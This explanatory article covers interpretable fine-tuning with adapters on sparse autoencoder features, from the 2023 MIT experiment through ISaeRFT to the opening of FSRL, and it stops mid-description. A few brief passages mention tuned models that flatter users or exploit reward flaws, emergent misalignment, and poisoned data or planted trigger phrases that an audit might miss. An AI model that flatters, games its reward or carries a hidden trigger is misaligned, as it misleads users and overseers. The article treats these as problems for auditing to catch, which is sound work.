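# Interpretable fine-tuning with adapters built on sparse autoencoder features

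## Sparse autoencoders, adapters and the idea of a readable update

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller, narrower set of examples, to give it a skill, a style or a way of behaving. Interpretable fine-tuning with sparse autoencoder features is a group of methods, developed since 2023, that aim to make the result of this training readable. The original model stays frozen, and training adjusts only a small added component, called an adapter, which turns features of the model's internal activity up or down. Many of these features have plain-language labels, so a person can, in principle, find out what the model learned by reading the list of changes.

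Ordinary fine-tuning leaves no such list. It updates every weight, and for GPT-3 that means 175 billion numbers, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, point out. No single weight stands for anything a person could name, so a table of 175 billion small differences explains nothing. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, add that the new behaviour and the old capabilities end up in the same parameters. When a tuned model turns out to flatter its users or to exploit flaws in its reward, the cause is hard to trace. An MIT project of 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders for a More Interpretable RLHF*, proposed an early remedy: train only parameters that belong to interpretable features, and leave everything else alone. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fitting a model to people's preferences.)

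### The residual stream and why its coordinates are hard to read

A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token position through a stack of layers. The layers do not overwrite this vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

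The attention step also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. The running vector is the residual stream, an idea introduced in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Layers pass information to one another through it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced in detail a case in which earlier layers wrote features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out. The stream is therefore a convenient place to intervene, because a vector added there is available to all later layers.

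Not every coordinate or MLP neuron stands for one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the activation space, a mixture of many neurons. The directions overlap, but this is workable because only a few features are present at any one time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) also adopts superposition as its starting hypothesis.

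### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much smaller network that tries to undo this packing. Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates. An encoder turns it into a longer vector $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the original from $f$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so every entry of $f$ is zero or positive. Each entry is a latent. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction $d_i$, the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activation when it is active, so the decoder's formula amounts to

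$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

A latent is a number inside the SAE, and a feature is the concept or pattern that people take the latent to represent. Papers often use the two words interchangeably, which is harmless until someone asks whether the latent actually represents that feature.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|f\|_1$$

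One term is the squared error between the original activation and its reconstruction. The other is the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active latents but worse reconstructions. The designer wants to limit the number of active latents, and uses the sum as a proxy because gradient descent can minimize it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) describes two later designs that control this number more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any latent below a learned threshold, and its loss includes the number of active latents.

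An SAE's L0 is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over tokens. Ferrao and colleagues used two public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAE for the two-billion-parameter model had about 65,000 latents, of which 73 were active on an average token. The SAE for the nine-billion-parameter model had about 16,000, of which 130 were active. So even before fine-tuning, a full description of one token's activation at one layer is a list of roughly a hundred latents.

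Sparsity is also mathematically necessary. An SAE has more latents than the activation has coordinates, and a long vector normally can't be recovered from a short one, because infinitely many long vectors fit. Bricken and colleagues note that the problem becomes solvable only because the long vector is mostly zeros. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation samples from a layer of 512 neurons.

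Neither term of the loss measures meaning or the effect of a decoder direction on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that they did not use downstream effects in training, so those effects could serve afterwards as an independent check on the features. Since training does not optimize for these effects, a latent's tidy effect on the output has to be established case by case.

Latents get their labels in a further step. Usually, software collects passages on which a latent is strongly active, marks its activity at each token, and prompts a language model to write a short description. The labels in Ferrao and colleagues' examples range from "code syntax" to "flattery". A common way to check a label is to give it alone to a model, have the model predict where the latent will be active in new text, and compare the prediction with the latent's actual activity. Both steps concern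 only which inputs activate the latent. It takes a separate experiment to find out whether increasing the flattery latent's activity makes the model flatter people.

### LoRA, IA3 and steering vectors

Feature adapters build on three older methods for changing a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. Two of them, LoRA and IA3, are forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains a small number of parameters and keeps the original weights frozen.

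LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0\,x + B A\,x$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 coordinates, so one of its square attention matrices has $12{,}288^2$, or about 151 million, weights. A rank-4 LoRA on that matrix has $4 \times (12{,}288 + 12{,}288) = 98{,}304$ trainable numbers, which is 1,536 times fewer. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training lets the tuned model run exactly as fast as the original. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better on the four model families that Hu and colleagues tested. *BaLoRA* (2026) still defines LoRA the same way.

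The update is still hard to read, even though it is small. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$, the pair $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ has the same product as $B$ and $A$. The individual entries could therefore be quite different in a model that behaves identically, so reading them one by one is hopeless. Only the product has a fixed meaning, and it again has 151 million entries.

IA3 is sparer still. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, multiply activations, entry by entry, by a learned vector $l$. Each layer gets three such vectors: one for the keys and one for the values (the two sets of vectors through which attention decides where to look and what to copy), and one for the inner activations of the MLP. In the MLP, with $\gamma$ as its nonlinearity, the formula is

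$$(l_{\text{ff}} \odot \gamma(W_1 x))\,W_2$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. All multipliers start at one, which again leaves the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model, T0-3B, on tasks with 20 to 70 examples each, and IA3 was the only PEFT method in their comparison that beat full fine-tuning. It remains in the literature on models of code, where *SynMOE* (2026) gives the same formulas.

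Each multiplier in an IA3 adapter can be read as a change to one unit. A multiplier of 1.3 on unit 507, for example, raises that unit's activation by 30 per cent. But unit 507, like any other neuron, may respond to unrelated inputs such as citations and Korean text, which makes the change hard to interpret. If the multiplier acted on an SAE latent instead, the latent's label could describe what was being scaled. The multiplier could still only strengthen or weaken features that are already present, because multiplying an inactive latent by any number gives zero. An additive offset can also introduce absent features.

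Steering vectors come from a different tradition, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) helped to establish. They leave the weights alone and add a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \lambda v$$

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) gives a simple method for computing $v$, which takes the average activation over texts with the desired property and subtracts the average over a sample of ordinary training text. The user chooses the strength $\lambda$, the layer and the token positions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and adds little overhead at run time. The vector is as hard to interpret as a LoRA matrix unless it happens to be an SAE decoder direction, in which case it comes with a label.

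| Method | What it introduces | Change to the vector it acts on | Does the change vary with the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | two thin matrices per weight matrix | adds $BAx$ to $W_0x$ | yes |
| IA3 | three vectors of multipliers per layer | adds $(l-1)\odot x$ to $x$ | yes, entry by entry in proportion to $x$ |
| Steering vector | one vector | adds $\lambda v$ to $x$ | no |

Whether a method's effect depends on the input (the last column) matters more than the usual division into methods that change weights and methods that change activations. That division is partly a matter of convention. Liu and colleagues present IA3 as a way of modifying activations, while Ferrao and colleagues group it with LoRA as a method that changes parameters. Both descriptions are correct because $l \odot Wx$ equals $(l \odot W)x$, which means the multipliers can be merged into the weights. Dependence on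 the input, however, affects what a method can do. A steering vector pushes activations in the same direction for a joke and a tax question, while what a LoRA adds depends on the activation it receives, even though its matrices are fixed after training.

A feature adapter, in the broad sense, is a trained component that outputs a set of changes to SAE latents. It may apply the same rule to each latent at every token, or compute a new set of changes from each activation. Ferrao and colleagues coined the term for their own method, which is of the second kind and aims to combine the flexibility of LoRA with the labels of feature steering.

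### Two ways to put an SAE into a running model

An adapter can change latents only if an SAE is part of the model's computation. There are two ways to include one, and the choice affects what a reader can conclude.

The more direct way is replacement. The SAE encodes the activation, the adapter changes $f$ into $f'$, and the decoder's output takes the place of the original vector:

$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,f' + b_{\text{dec}}$$

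All later layers then run on $x'$. The MIT project did this, replacing the output of one MLP with that of the SAE. Anything the SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from $x'$, so the model changes even if the adapter edits nothing. Chen and colleagues report a significant rise in prediction loss from the substitution alone.

The alternative is error add-back. It computes the reconstruction error on the unedited latents and adds it to the result:

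$$x' = (W_{\text{dec}}\,f' + b_{\text{dec}}) + (x - \hat{x}) = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(f' - f)$$

The biases cancel. If $f' = f$, the model is unchanged. Otherwise, the adapter in effect adds a vector to the residual stream. This vector, the residual edit, is a weighted sum of the decoder directions of the latents that changed. Ferrao and colleagues use this form with an adapter that outputs a vector $v$ of proposed changes. Because an SAE's latents are never negative, the edited latents are $f' = \text{ReLU}(f + v)$.

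Because of the ReLU, such an adapter's output can differ from the change it makes to the latents. Suppose an SAE has three latents with the values $f = (3, 0, 1)$, and the adapter outputs $v = (-5, -2, 2)$. Then $f + v = (-2, -2, 3)$, the ReLU turns this into $f' = (0, 0, 3)$, and the actual change is $f' - f = (-3, 0, 2)$. Someone reading $v$ would conclude that the adapter suppressed the second latent, which was already off, and would overestimate how much it suppressed the first. The accurate measure of the edit is $f' - f$. An L0 computed on $v$ can also exceed the number of latents that changed, as it does here.

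### Training on preferences

Several experiments with feature adapters use preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers. Each example has a prompt $q$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Classical RLHF fits a separate reward model to such comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this training:

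$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|q)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a scaling constant; the loss is the average of this quantity over the pairs. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model as well. Their Simple Preference Optimization scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which removes the handicap of long answers, and asks the chosen answer to win by a margin $\gamma$:

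$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w|q) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l|q) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat answers, but its loss has no term that keeps the tuned model near the original. Meng and colleagues found that a small learning rate and varied data were enough to keep it close in their full fine-tuning runs, though this may not hold for an adapter that moves SAE latents. Preference data is also a good test for readable updates, because the pairs record which answer won but not why. Length, tone, accuracy and formatting may all have played a part, and a readable adapter ought to show which of them the model picked up.

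### What a readable update requires

A list of feature changes explains what fine-tuning did only if the change involves few features, the labels describe what those features do to the output, and nothing important happens outside the features. Bricken and colleagues set similar tests for SAEs. Their tests require that people can interpret both when a feature is active and what changing it does downstream, that the two interpretations agree, and that the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does.

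The requirement that an update use few features is the easiest to measure and the easiest to appear to meet. An adapter that changes 60 latents per token sounds sparse, but over a 300-token answer it makes 18,000 changes, possibly to thousands of different latents. A reader then has to summarise them, and the summary is an interpretation with its own errors. The list of changed features is also not unique. The larger SAE in the MIT project has 16,384 latents for a vector of 4,096 dimensions, so it has four times as many decoder directions as dimensions, and many different combinations of features add up to the same residual edit. The later layers receive only the sum. A short list is therefore one of many ways to describe the edit, and its shortness is some reason to think it is the right one, but not proof.

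Accurate labels are harder to achieve for an adapter than for an SAE that only observes. Labels are based on ordinary text, where a latent takes typical values and fires alongside the latents it usually appears with. Training can push the latent to ten times its typical value, or activate it where it never fires naturally. Even a label that perfectly predicts when a latent fires may be little help in predicting its effect under these conditions.

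The two insertion methods differ in what the feature changes leave unexplained. With error add-back, the edit lies wholly in decoder directions, but later layers respond nonlinearly to the edit combined with the error the features don't capture. Replacement removes that error from the stream at that point, but the damage from reconstruction is present throughout training, and an adapter can lower its loss by repairing some of it. The list of changes doesn't distinguish features that increased for this reason from those that increased because of the task.

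## Learning one scale or offset per feature: the 2023 MIT experiment and ISaeRFT

The simplest feature adapter learns one number for each latent and either multiplies the latent by that number or adds the number to it, in the same way at every token. *Sparse Autoencoders for a More Interpretable RLHF* describes what seems to be the first trial of this idea. Despite its title, the paper contains no RLHF. The MIT students who wrote it had planned to use PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but existing libraries could not run it on a transformer with an SAE spliced in, so they used ordinary fine-tuning instead. They had also hoped to tune a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but ran out of memory on their single GPU.

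### A flat loss and two readable features

They ended up with Pythia 70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters, and an SAE of 2,048 latents whose output took the place of one MLP's. Write $a_i$ for the number that the encoder computes for latent $i$ before the ReLU, so that an ordinary SAE has $f_i = \text{ReLU}(a_i)$. The students gave each latent a scale $c_i$ and an offset $o_i$:

$$f'_i = \text{ReLU}(c_i\,a_i + o_i)$$

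Training could change only these 4,096 numbers. It ran for 2,000 steps on batches of eight arithmetic questions, such as "What is (2 * 7) + 2?"

The SAE was a poor match for the model because the students had trained it on activations from Pythia 70M Chess, a variant fine-tuned on chess data, and then inserted it into the base model. They place it in layer one when they describe the method but in layer 4 when they report the results. Inserting an SAE normally raises the loss, but here the loss on the arithmetic data fell from 6.449 to 6.270 before any fine-tuning. The students call this unexpected and don't explain it. Perhaps the original MLP's output was raising the loss on such unusual text, and the poorly matched SAE weakened that output. Setting the MLP's output to zero would have tested this guess, but the students report such a run only for the larger model.

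Fine-tuning then left the loss at 6.270. If this is the average negative log-probability per token, it is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 530 tokens, even though the text repeats the same few words in every line. Offsets can supply a nearly constant push towards those words, which should have lowered the loss considerably. The students suspected that their model was too small and expected a larger one to do better, but a fault in the setup seems at least as likely.

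Some of the scales still changed, and the students looked up the latents whose scales had changed most. The largest increase was for feature 1338, which activates on colons. Every line of the data contains two colons, so the students think it makes sense for the tuned model to predict colons more readily. But a latent that activates on a colon most directly influences the prediction of the token after it, so the feature's label doesn't support their claim about predicting colons. On the examples the students list, the latent also activated only slightly more strongly after training.

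Feature 619, which activates on newlines, was at the other end. In the chess data a newline always comes before "Score:", and in the arithmetic data before "Answer:". The students suggest that the feature encoded a chess-specific behavior that training would tend to suppress. Direct logit attribution would settle this by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the feature makes more or less likely. The students name this check but did not run it.

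Both explanations are plausible, but there is no improvement for them to explain. A readout is useful because it connects a change in the adapter to something the model learned, and as far as the loss shows, this model learned nothing. Colons and newlines are also among the most frequent tokens in the data, so their latents had more chances to move than most. A second run on the same questions with scrambled answers would have helped. If colons and newlines had topped the list again, the list would have reflected the format of the data, not arithmetic.

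The students found that about two thirds of the scales had gone down, while the offsets had split roughly evenly between up and down. Weight decay would tend to produce this pattern, although the students' figures don't show how much of it the decay accounts for. They trained with the AdamW optimiser, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, even when its gradient is zero. At their settings (a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and a weight decay of $10^{-2}$), each step multiplies a parameter by $1 - 10^{-5}$, which comes to a factor of 0.98 over 2,000 steps. A scale that started at one and belonged to a latent that never fired would therefore finish at 0.98 and count as inhibited, while an offset that started at zero would stay there. Applying the decay to $c_i - 1$ instead of $c_i$ would have avoided the problem.

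### The edit that a scale makes

Leave the offsets aside for a moment. For any positive scale, $\text{ReLU}(c_i a_i)$ equals $c_i\,\text{ReLU}(a_i)$, so it makes no difference whether the multiplication comes before or after the ReLU. The new latent is $f'_i = c_i f_i$, the change is $(c_i - 1) f_i$, and with error add-back the residual edit is

$$\Delta = \sum_i (c_i - 1)\, f_i\, d_i.$$

With replacement, as in the MIT experiment, the same sum is the difference between the edited and the unedited reconstruction.

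Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the SAE three latents, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Training has produced the scales $c = (1.5, 3, 0.5)$. On some token the latents are $f = (2, 0, 1)$. Then

$$\Delta = 0.5 \cdot 2 \cdot (1,0) \;+\; 2 \cdot 0 \cdot (0,1) \;-\; 0.5 \cdot 1 \cdot (0.6,0.8) = (0.7,\,-0.4).$$

The second latent has by far the largest scale but contributes nothing, because it is off. The first adds 1 to the first coordinate, and turning down the third subtracts 0.3 from it, since their directions overlap. On another token, with $f = (0, 1, 1)$, the same three scales give an edit of $(-0.3, 1.6)$, which points in a very different direction. The scales therefore describe only what happens if certain latents fire, so a reader also needs the latents' values on a given text to know what the adapter does to it.

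Offsets behave differently, and their effect depends on whether they are added before or after the ReLU. Suppose a latent has $c_i = 1$ and $o_i = 0.6$, with the offset added before the ReLU. On a token where $a_i = -0.4$, the latent would normally be off, but it now has the value $\text{ReLU}(-0.4 + 0.6) = 0.2$. Where $a_i = 1$, it rises to 1.6, and where $a_i = -3$, it stays off. The offset has lowered the latent's firing threshold from 0 to $-0.6$, so the latent also fires on tokens that only faintly resemble its usual ones. How many extra tokens it fires on depends on how often $a_i$ falls between $-0.6$ and 0, which can't be determined from the offset alone. The latent's label may not cover these tokens.

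An offset added after the ReLU, with no second ReLU following it, contributes the same vector $o_i d_i$ at every token, regardless of the text. Together, the offsets for all features add the constant $\sum_i o_i d_i$, which is a steering vector written as a weighted sum of feature directions.

The effect of a negative scale depends on whether it is applied before or after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, a scale of $-1$ turns the latent off wherever it used to fire and on wherever $a_i$ was negative, which for a sparse latent is nearly everywhere. After the ReLU, the same scale reverses the latent's contribution where it fires and has no effect elsewhere. A table of learned scales that includes negative values is therefore ambiguous unless it also states where the scale is applied.

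### From a comment thread to a prototype

The next attempt grew out of a discussion about which SAEs to build on. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's own computation. Their remedy is to train the SAE so that the model's final output stays the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. They announced the paper in May 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much informal work on interpretability appears. A commenter named Matthew asked there for labelled SAEs of this kind, because he wanted to put a small trainable network on the latents:

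$$f' = f + \text{FFNN}(f)$$

In his notation, $z$ stands for the latents and FFNN for a feed-forward network with one hidden layer. Each row of the network's first weight matrix would test for a condition on the latents, such as one being active while another is not, and the corresponding column of the second matrix would be the edit to make if that condition holds. He argued that people were already intervening on SAE latents by hand, and that a trained component, unlike human choices, would scale with data and computing power.

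Dan Braun liked the idea but noted that the network would be large, because its input and output both have to be as wide as the SAE. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates, the SAEs had 60 times as many latents, or 46,080. With 16 hidden units, the network would have $2 \times 16 \times 46{,}080$, or about 1.5 million, weights. A rank-16 LoRA on a 768-by-768 matrix has 24,576. Braun's team had also labelled only 200 randomly chosen latents in each SAE, enough to estimate quality but not to interpret an adapter. Someone else in the thread suggested training first and then labelling only the latents that had changed most. This would avoid most of the labelling, provided there is a sound way to tell which latents have changed most.

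Another reply offered two cheaper designs. The first trains the small network directly on the residual stream, with no SAE involved, and translates its weights afterwards. If the network's hidden layer starts by computing $W_{\text{in}}\,x$, then substituting the SAE's decomposition of $x$ gives

$$W_{\text{in}}\,x = W_{\text{in}}\,b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(W_{\text{in}}\,d_i) + W_{\text{in}}\,(x - \hat{x}).$$

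The vector $W_{\text{in}}\,d_i$ gives how strongly latent $i$ drives each hidden unit, so the input weights can be read in terms of features without adding overhead to training. The last term is the network's response to the reconstruction error, which the translation does not capture. Because training did not favour a short list of latents, nearly every latent will have some influence on every hidden unit. The person who suggested this approach conceded that it is not the same as working with the SAE's features throughout.

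The second design drops the weight matrices and learns only one offset per latent. The reasoning in the reply was that if SAE features are the right units, steering with them should work, and a vector of offsets is a learned steering pattern. Very sparse or very narrow matrices would be intermediate designs. This reasoning rested on a hunch that an SAE's advantage is sparsity and that low rank exploits the wrong property. The hunch seems right about readability. A rank-16 network on 46,080 latents is small by fine-tuning standards, but each of its 16 hidden values is a weighted sum over all 46,080 latents. Only a modest number of latents are active on any one token, which makes a single edit easier to explain but hardly helps in stating the network's general rule.

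On 16 May 2025, almost exactly a year later, Matthew Khoriaty (very probably the same Matthew) published a working prototype of Interpretable Sparse Autoencoder Representation Fine-Tuning (ISaeRFT) on LessWrong. Feed-forward networks remained part of the plan, but the code supported only a vector of scales modelled on IA3, $f'_i = c_i f_i$. This is equivalent to a diagonal matrix, the sparsest one could put on the latents. The adapter therefore has only one number per feature, but it can't raise one latent in response to another.

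Khoriaty attached the scales to a Matryoshka SAE on the residual stream after block 20 of Gemma 2's two-billion-parameter model. This type of SAE trains nested groups of latents so that the first few give a rough reconstruction on their own and later ones add detail. He built the adapter in the format of Hugging Face's PEFT library, so the company's standard trainers for supervised fine-tuning and DPO work with it unmodified. This removes the obstacle that had kept the MIT students from preference training. The software logs each of the more than 32,000 scales as a separate curve. In some runs, each curve is marked with its latent's label, so a user can search for a concept and watch its scale change.

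The only quantitative result is that the DPO loss falls significantly in as few as 20 steps. This shows that the scales can be trained, which the MIT experiment did not show, but not that the model improved. Training tens of thousands of free parameters can lower the loss on a handful of preference pairs without improving results on new ones, and Khoriaty notes that the Hugging Face trainer could not evaluate his type of model on held-out data during training. He describes the work as very early, with no major proof of concept, and asks others to experiment with the code. He had not yet compared it with IA3 at an equal number of parameters, or with steering vectors built by hand. LessWrong's index page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* still showed no comments on the post in April 2026, and no follow-up with results seems to have appeared.

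The aims are more developed than the results. One aim is to audit a dataset by training the scales on it and seeing which features go up, so that a harmful bias or poisoned subset can be caught before the data is used on a real model. Khoriaty hopes the method could help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Another aim is to check the latents' labels. If training on helpful answers affects latents with irrelevant labels but not the expected ones, the labels may be wrong, or the latents may not do what people assume.

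Pursuing both aims with the same run is difficult because auditing the data requires assuming that the labels are correct, while checking the labels requires assuming that the content of the data is known. Suppose training on polite answers doubles a latent labelled "French cuisine". The scale of 2 would fit equally well if the data contained a surprising number of recipes, if the label were wrong, or if the latent had an unnoticed side effect on tone.

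One of the next steps Khoriaty lists is a test that could settle the question. He would take a preference dataset that labels the kind of behaviour each pair concerns, reverse the preferences for one kind, such as vulgarity, and check whether the change can be detected from the scales. Because the experimenter knows exactly what was altered, comparing adapters trained on the original and altered data would isolate its effect. The test would be harder, and closer to a real audit, if the person reading the scales didn't know which behaviour had been reversed.

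Even with accurate labels, scales might struggle with this test because a scale has no effect while its latent is off. During training, the model's input includes the vulgar answer, so a vulgarity latent can fire from the first swear word onwards and its scale can rise. When the tuned model generates its own answer, the latent is off until a swear word appears. The adapter could therefore make a vulgar answer more vulgar without making the model more likely to start one. A reader who saw the vulgarity scale at 2 would expect a bigger change in behaviour than the model showed.

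### Why rarely active latents train badly

Many of Khoriaty's 32,000 curves are flat. The reason follows from the edit formula. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited vector at token $t$, then the gradient for one scale is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c_i} = \sum_t f_{i,t}\,(g_t \cdot d_i).$$

Tokens on which a latent is off contribute nothing to the gradient of its scale. If a latent fires once in 10,000 tokens and each batch has 4,000 tokens, it fires 0.4 times per batch on average. If those firings are spread at random, about two thirds of batches give its scale no gradient. A flat curve for the scale can therefore mean that the latent fired often but changing its scale would not have lowered the loss, or that the latent never fired. The effect of more data is unknown only in the second case. Reporting an activation count beside each scale would distinguish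 the two.

Offsets before the ReLU have the same limitation. No gradient passes through a ReLU whose output is zero, so training adjusts a latent's offset only on tokens where the latent is already active. The offset then applies to every token, so when it switches the latent on in a new context, this may be a side effect of training on other tokens.

Sparse gradients also interact badly with Adam, the usual optimiser (AdamW is a variant of it). For each parameter Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares:

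$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

It then moves the parameter by $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$ against the gradient, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. (A correction for the first steps and a tiny constant in the denominator don't matter here.) With the default values, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the scale of a latent that is always active and has a steady gradient moves by $\eta$ per step. If a latent has been silent for thousands of steps and then appears once with gradient $g$, its averages jump from zero to $m = 0.1g$ and $v = 0.001g^2$, so the first move is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ learning rates. Its gradient then returns to zero, but the scale keeps moving because $m$ decays gradually. In total, a single appearance moves the scale by about 32 learning rates, regardless of the gradient's size. At a learning rate of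 $10^{-3}$, that is a change of 0.03 from one token.

Khoriaty noticed that the defaults might not suit such gradients and suspected that a larger $\beta_2$ would carry information for longer and keep a scale from being pushed up and then, much later, down again. This probably wouldn't work, because $\beta_2$ controls how long past squared gradients affect their average, and squared gradients have no sign, so raising it can't help opposite pushes cancel. It can even make the updates larger. With $\beta_2 = 0.9999$ and a long enough run, an isolated appearance moves the scale by about 100 times the learning rate instead of 32. A larger $\beta_2$ would help with a latent that had produced one large gradient and later produces small ones. For latents that are just rare, a sparse version of Adam, which updates the two averages only on steps where the latent has a gradient, seems like a more direct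 solution.

### Which changes matter most

Khoriaty ends his post by asking for help. He wants software to write a readable report of what changed, which requires knowing which of the 32,000 scales matter. Latents fire at different rates and strengths, so their scales can't be compared directly. The MIT students sorted by scale, but the optimiser's treatment of rare latents is one reason to distrust that ranking.

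The edit formula supplies an alternative. If a latent is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, with an average value $\mu_i$ when active, then its average contribution to the residual edit has the size

$$|c_i - 1|\; p_i\, \mu_i\, \|d_i\|.$$

Another method, which takes more compute, is to set one scale back to 1, leave the others as trained, and measure how much the loss rises. The table shows the results of all three methods for three invented latents whose decoder directions have length 1.

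| Latent | Scale | Active on | Average value when active | Distance of scale from 1 | Average edit size | Rise in loss when reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | 3.00 | 0.01% of tokens | 5 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Commas | 1.05 | 40% of tokens | 10 | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.0010 |
| Apologies | 0.60 | 2% of tokens | 4 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 0.0150 |

Each method ranks a different latent first. If latents are ranked by scale, the adapter seems mainly to affect legal citations, which rarely come up. Ranking by average edit size puts commas first, because a tiny change on 40 per cent of tokens adds up. Ranking by effect on the loss suggests that the adapter mainly makes the model apologise less, which is presumably what someone investigating a preference dataset would want to know.

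Average edit size takes little compute, since one pass over some text gives $p_i$ and $\mu_i$ for all latents. But it measures how far the adapter moves the stream, and later layers may respond strongly to a short move in one direction but not to a long one in another. The average also obscures large edits that occur on few tokens. The edit has size 10 on the few tokens where the citation latent fires, compared with 0.5 for commas. If the rare latent stood for a trigger phrase planted by an attacker, the average would hide what a data audit is meant to find. An audit report should list the largest edit on any token next to the average, and measure both on text that includes the suspicious material.

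Resetting each scale to 1 to measure its effect takes 32,000 evaluations for 32,000 latents. A faster method estimates the effect by multiplying each scale's distance from 1 by its gradient. It needs only a single backward pass, which gives the gradients for all scales. The estimate fails at the end of successful training, because the gradients are then close to zero for the scales that training has adjusted best. Suppose the loss depends on one scale as $(c - 1.5)^2$ and training has found $c = 1.5$. The gradient there is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but going back to $c = 1$ would raise the loss by 0.25. Using the gradient at $c = 1$ instead gives 0.5, twice the true figure. Using the average gradient along the straight path from the untrained scales to the trained ones gives exactly 0.25, and a few dozen points on the path are usually enough for a good approximation.

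Averaging along the path has a further advantage when latents overlap. If two latents with nearly the same decoder direction have both gone up, resetting either one may cost little because the other still does the job, and both end up near the bottom of the list. The path method divides the credit between them. Its contributions also add up to the total change in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) - \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{1}) = \sum_i (c_i - 1) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c_i}\bigl(\mathbf{1} + t\,(c - \mathbf{1})\bigr)\,dt$$

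Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of untrained scales, all equal to one. The sum can include offsets in the same way, starting from zero. In the MIT experiment, the total was zero to three decimal places. The contributions of the colon latent, the newline latent and the other 2,046 latents must therefore have cancelled out or been negligible, and ranking the latents by effect on the loss would have shown this before anyone looked up a label.

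## Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning: design and performance

Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), which Ferrao and colleagues published in September 2025, computes a new set of changes to the latents from each activation and can raise any latent on any token. A learned scale, by contrast, follows the same rule at every token and can't switch on a latent that is off. According to the LessWrong post *Alignment does not need to be opaque*, FSRL began at a hackathon run by Apart and Goodfire, two organisations that work on AI safety and interpretability. The name is a little misleading because the main experiments use SimPO, which trains the model on a fixed set of preference pairs instead of rewarding answers it generates during training.

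### From an activation to a list of changes

Take the residual vector $x$ at one token. FSRL trains a matrix $W_a$ with one row per latent, and a bias $b_a$, which together produce one number for each latent:

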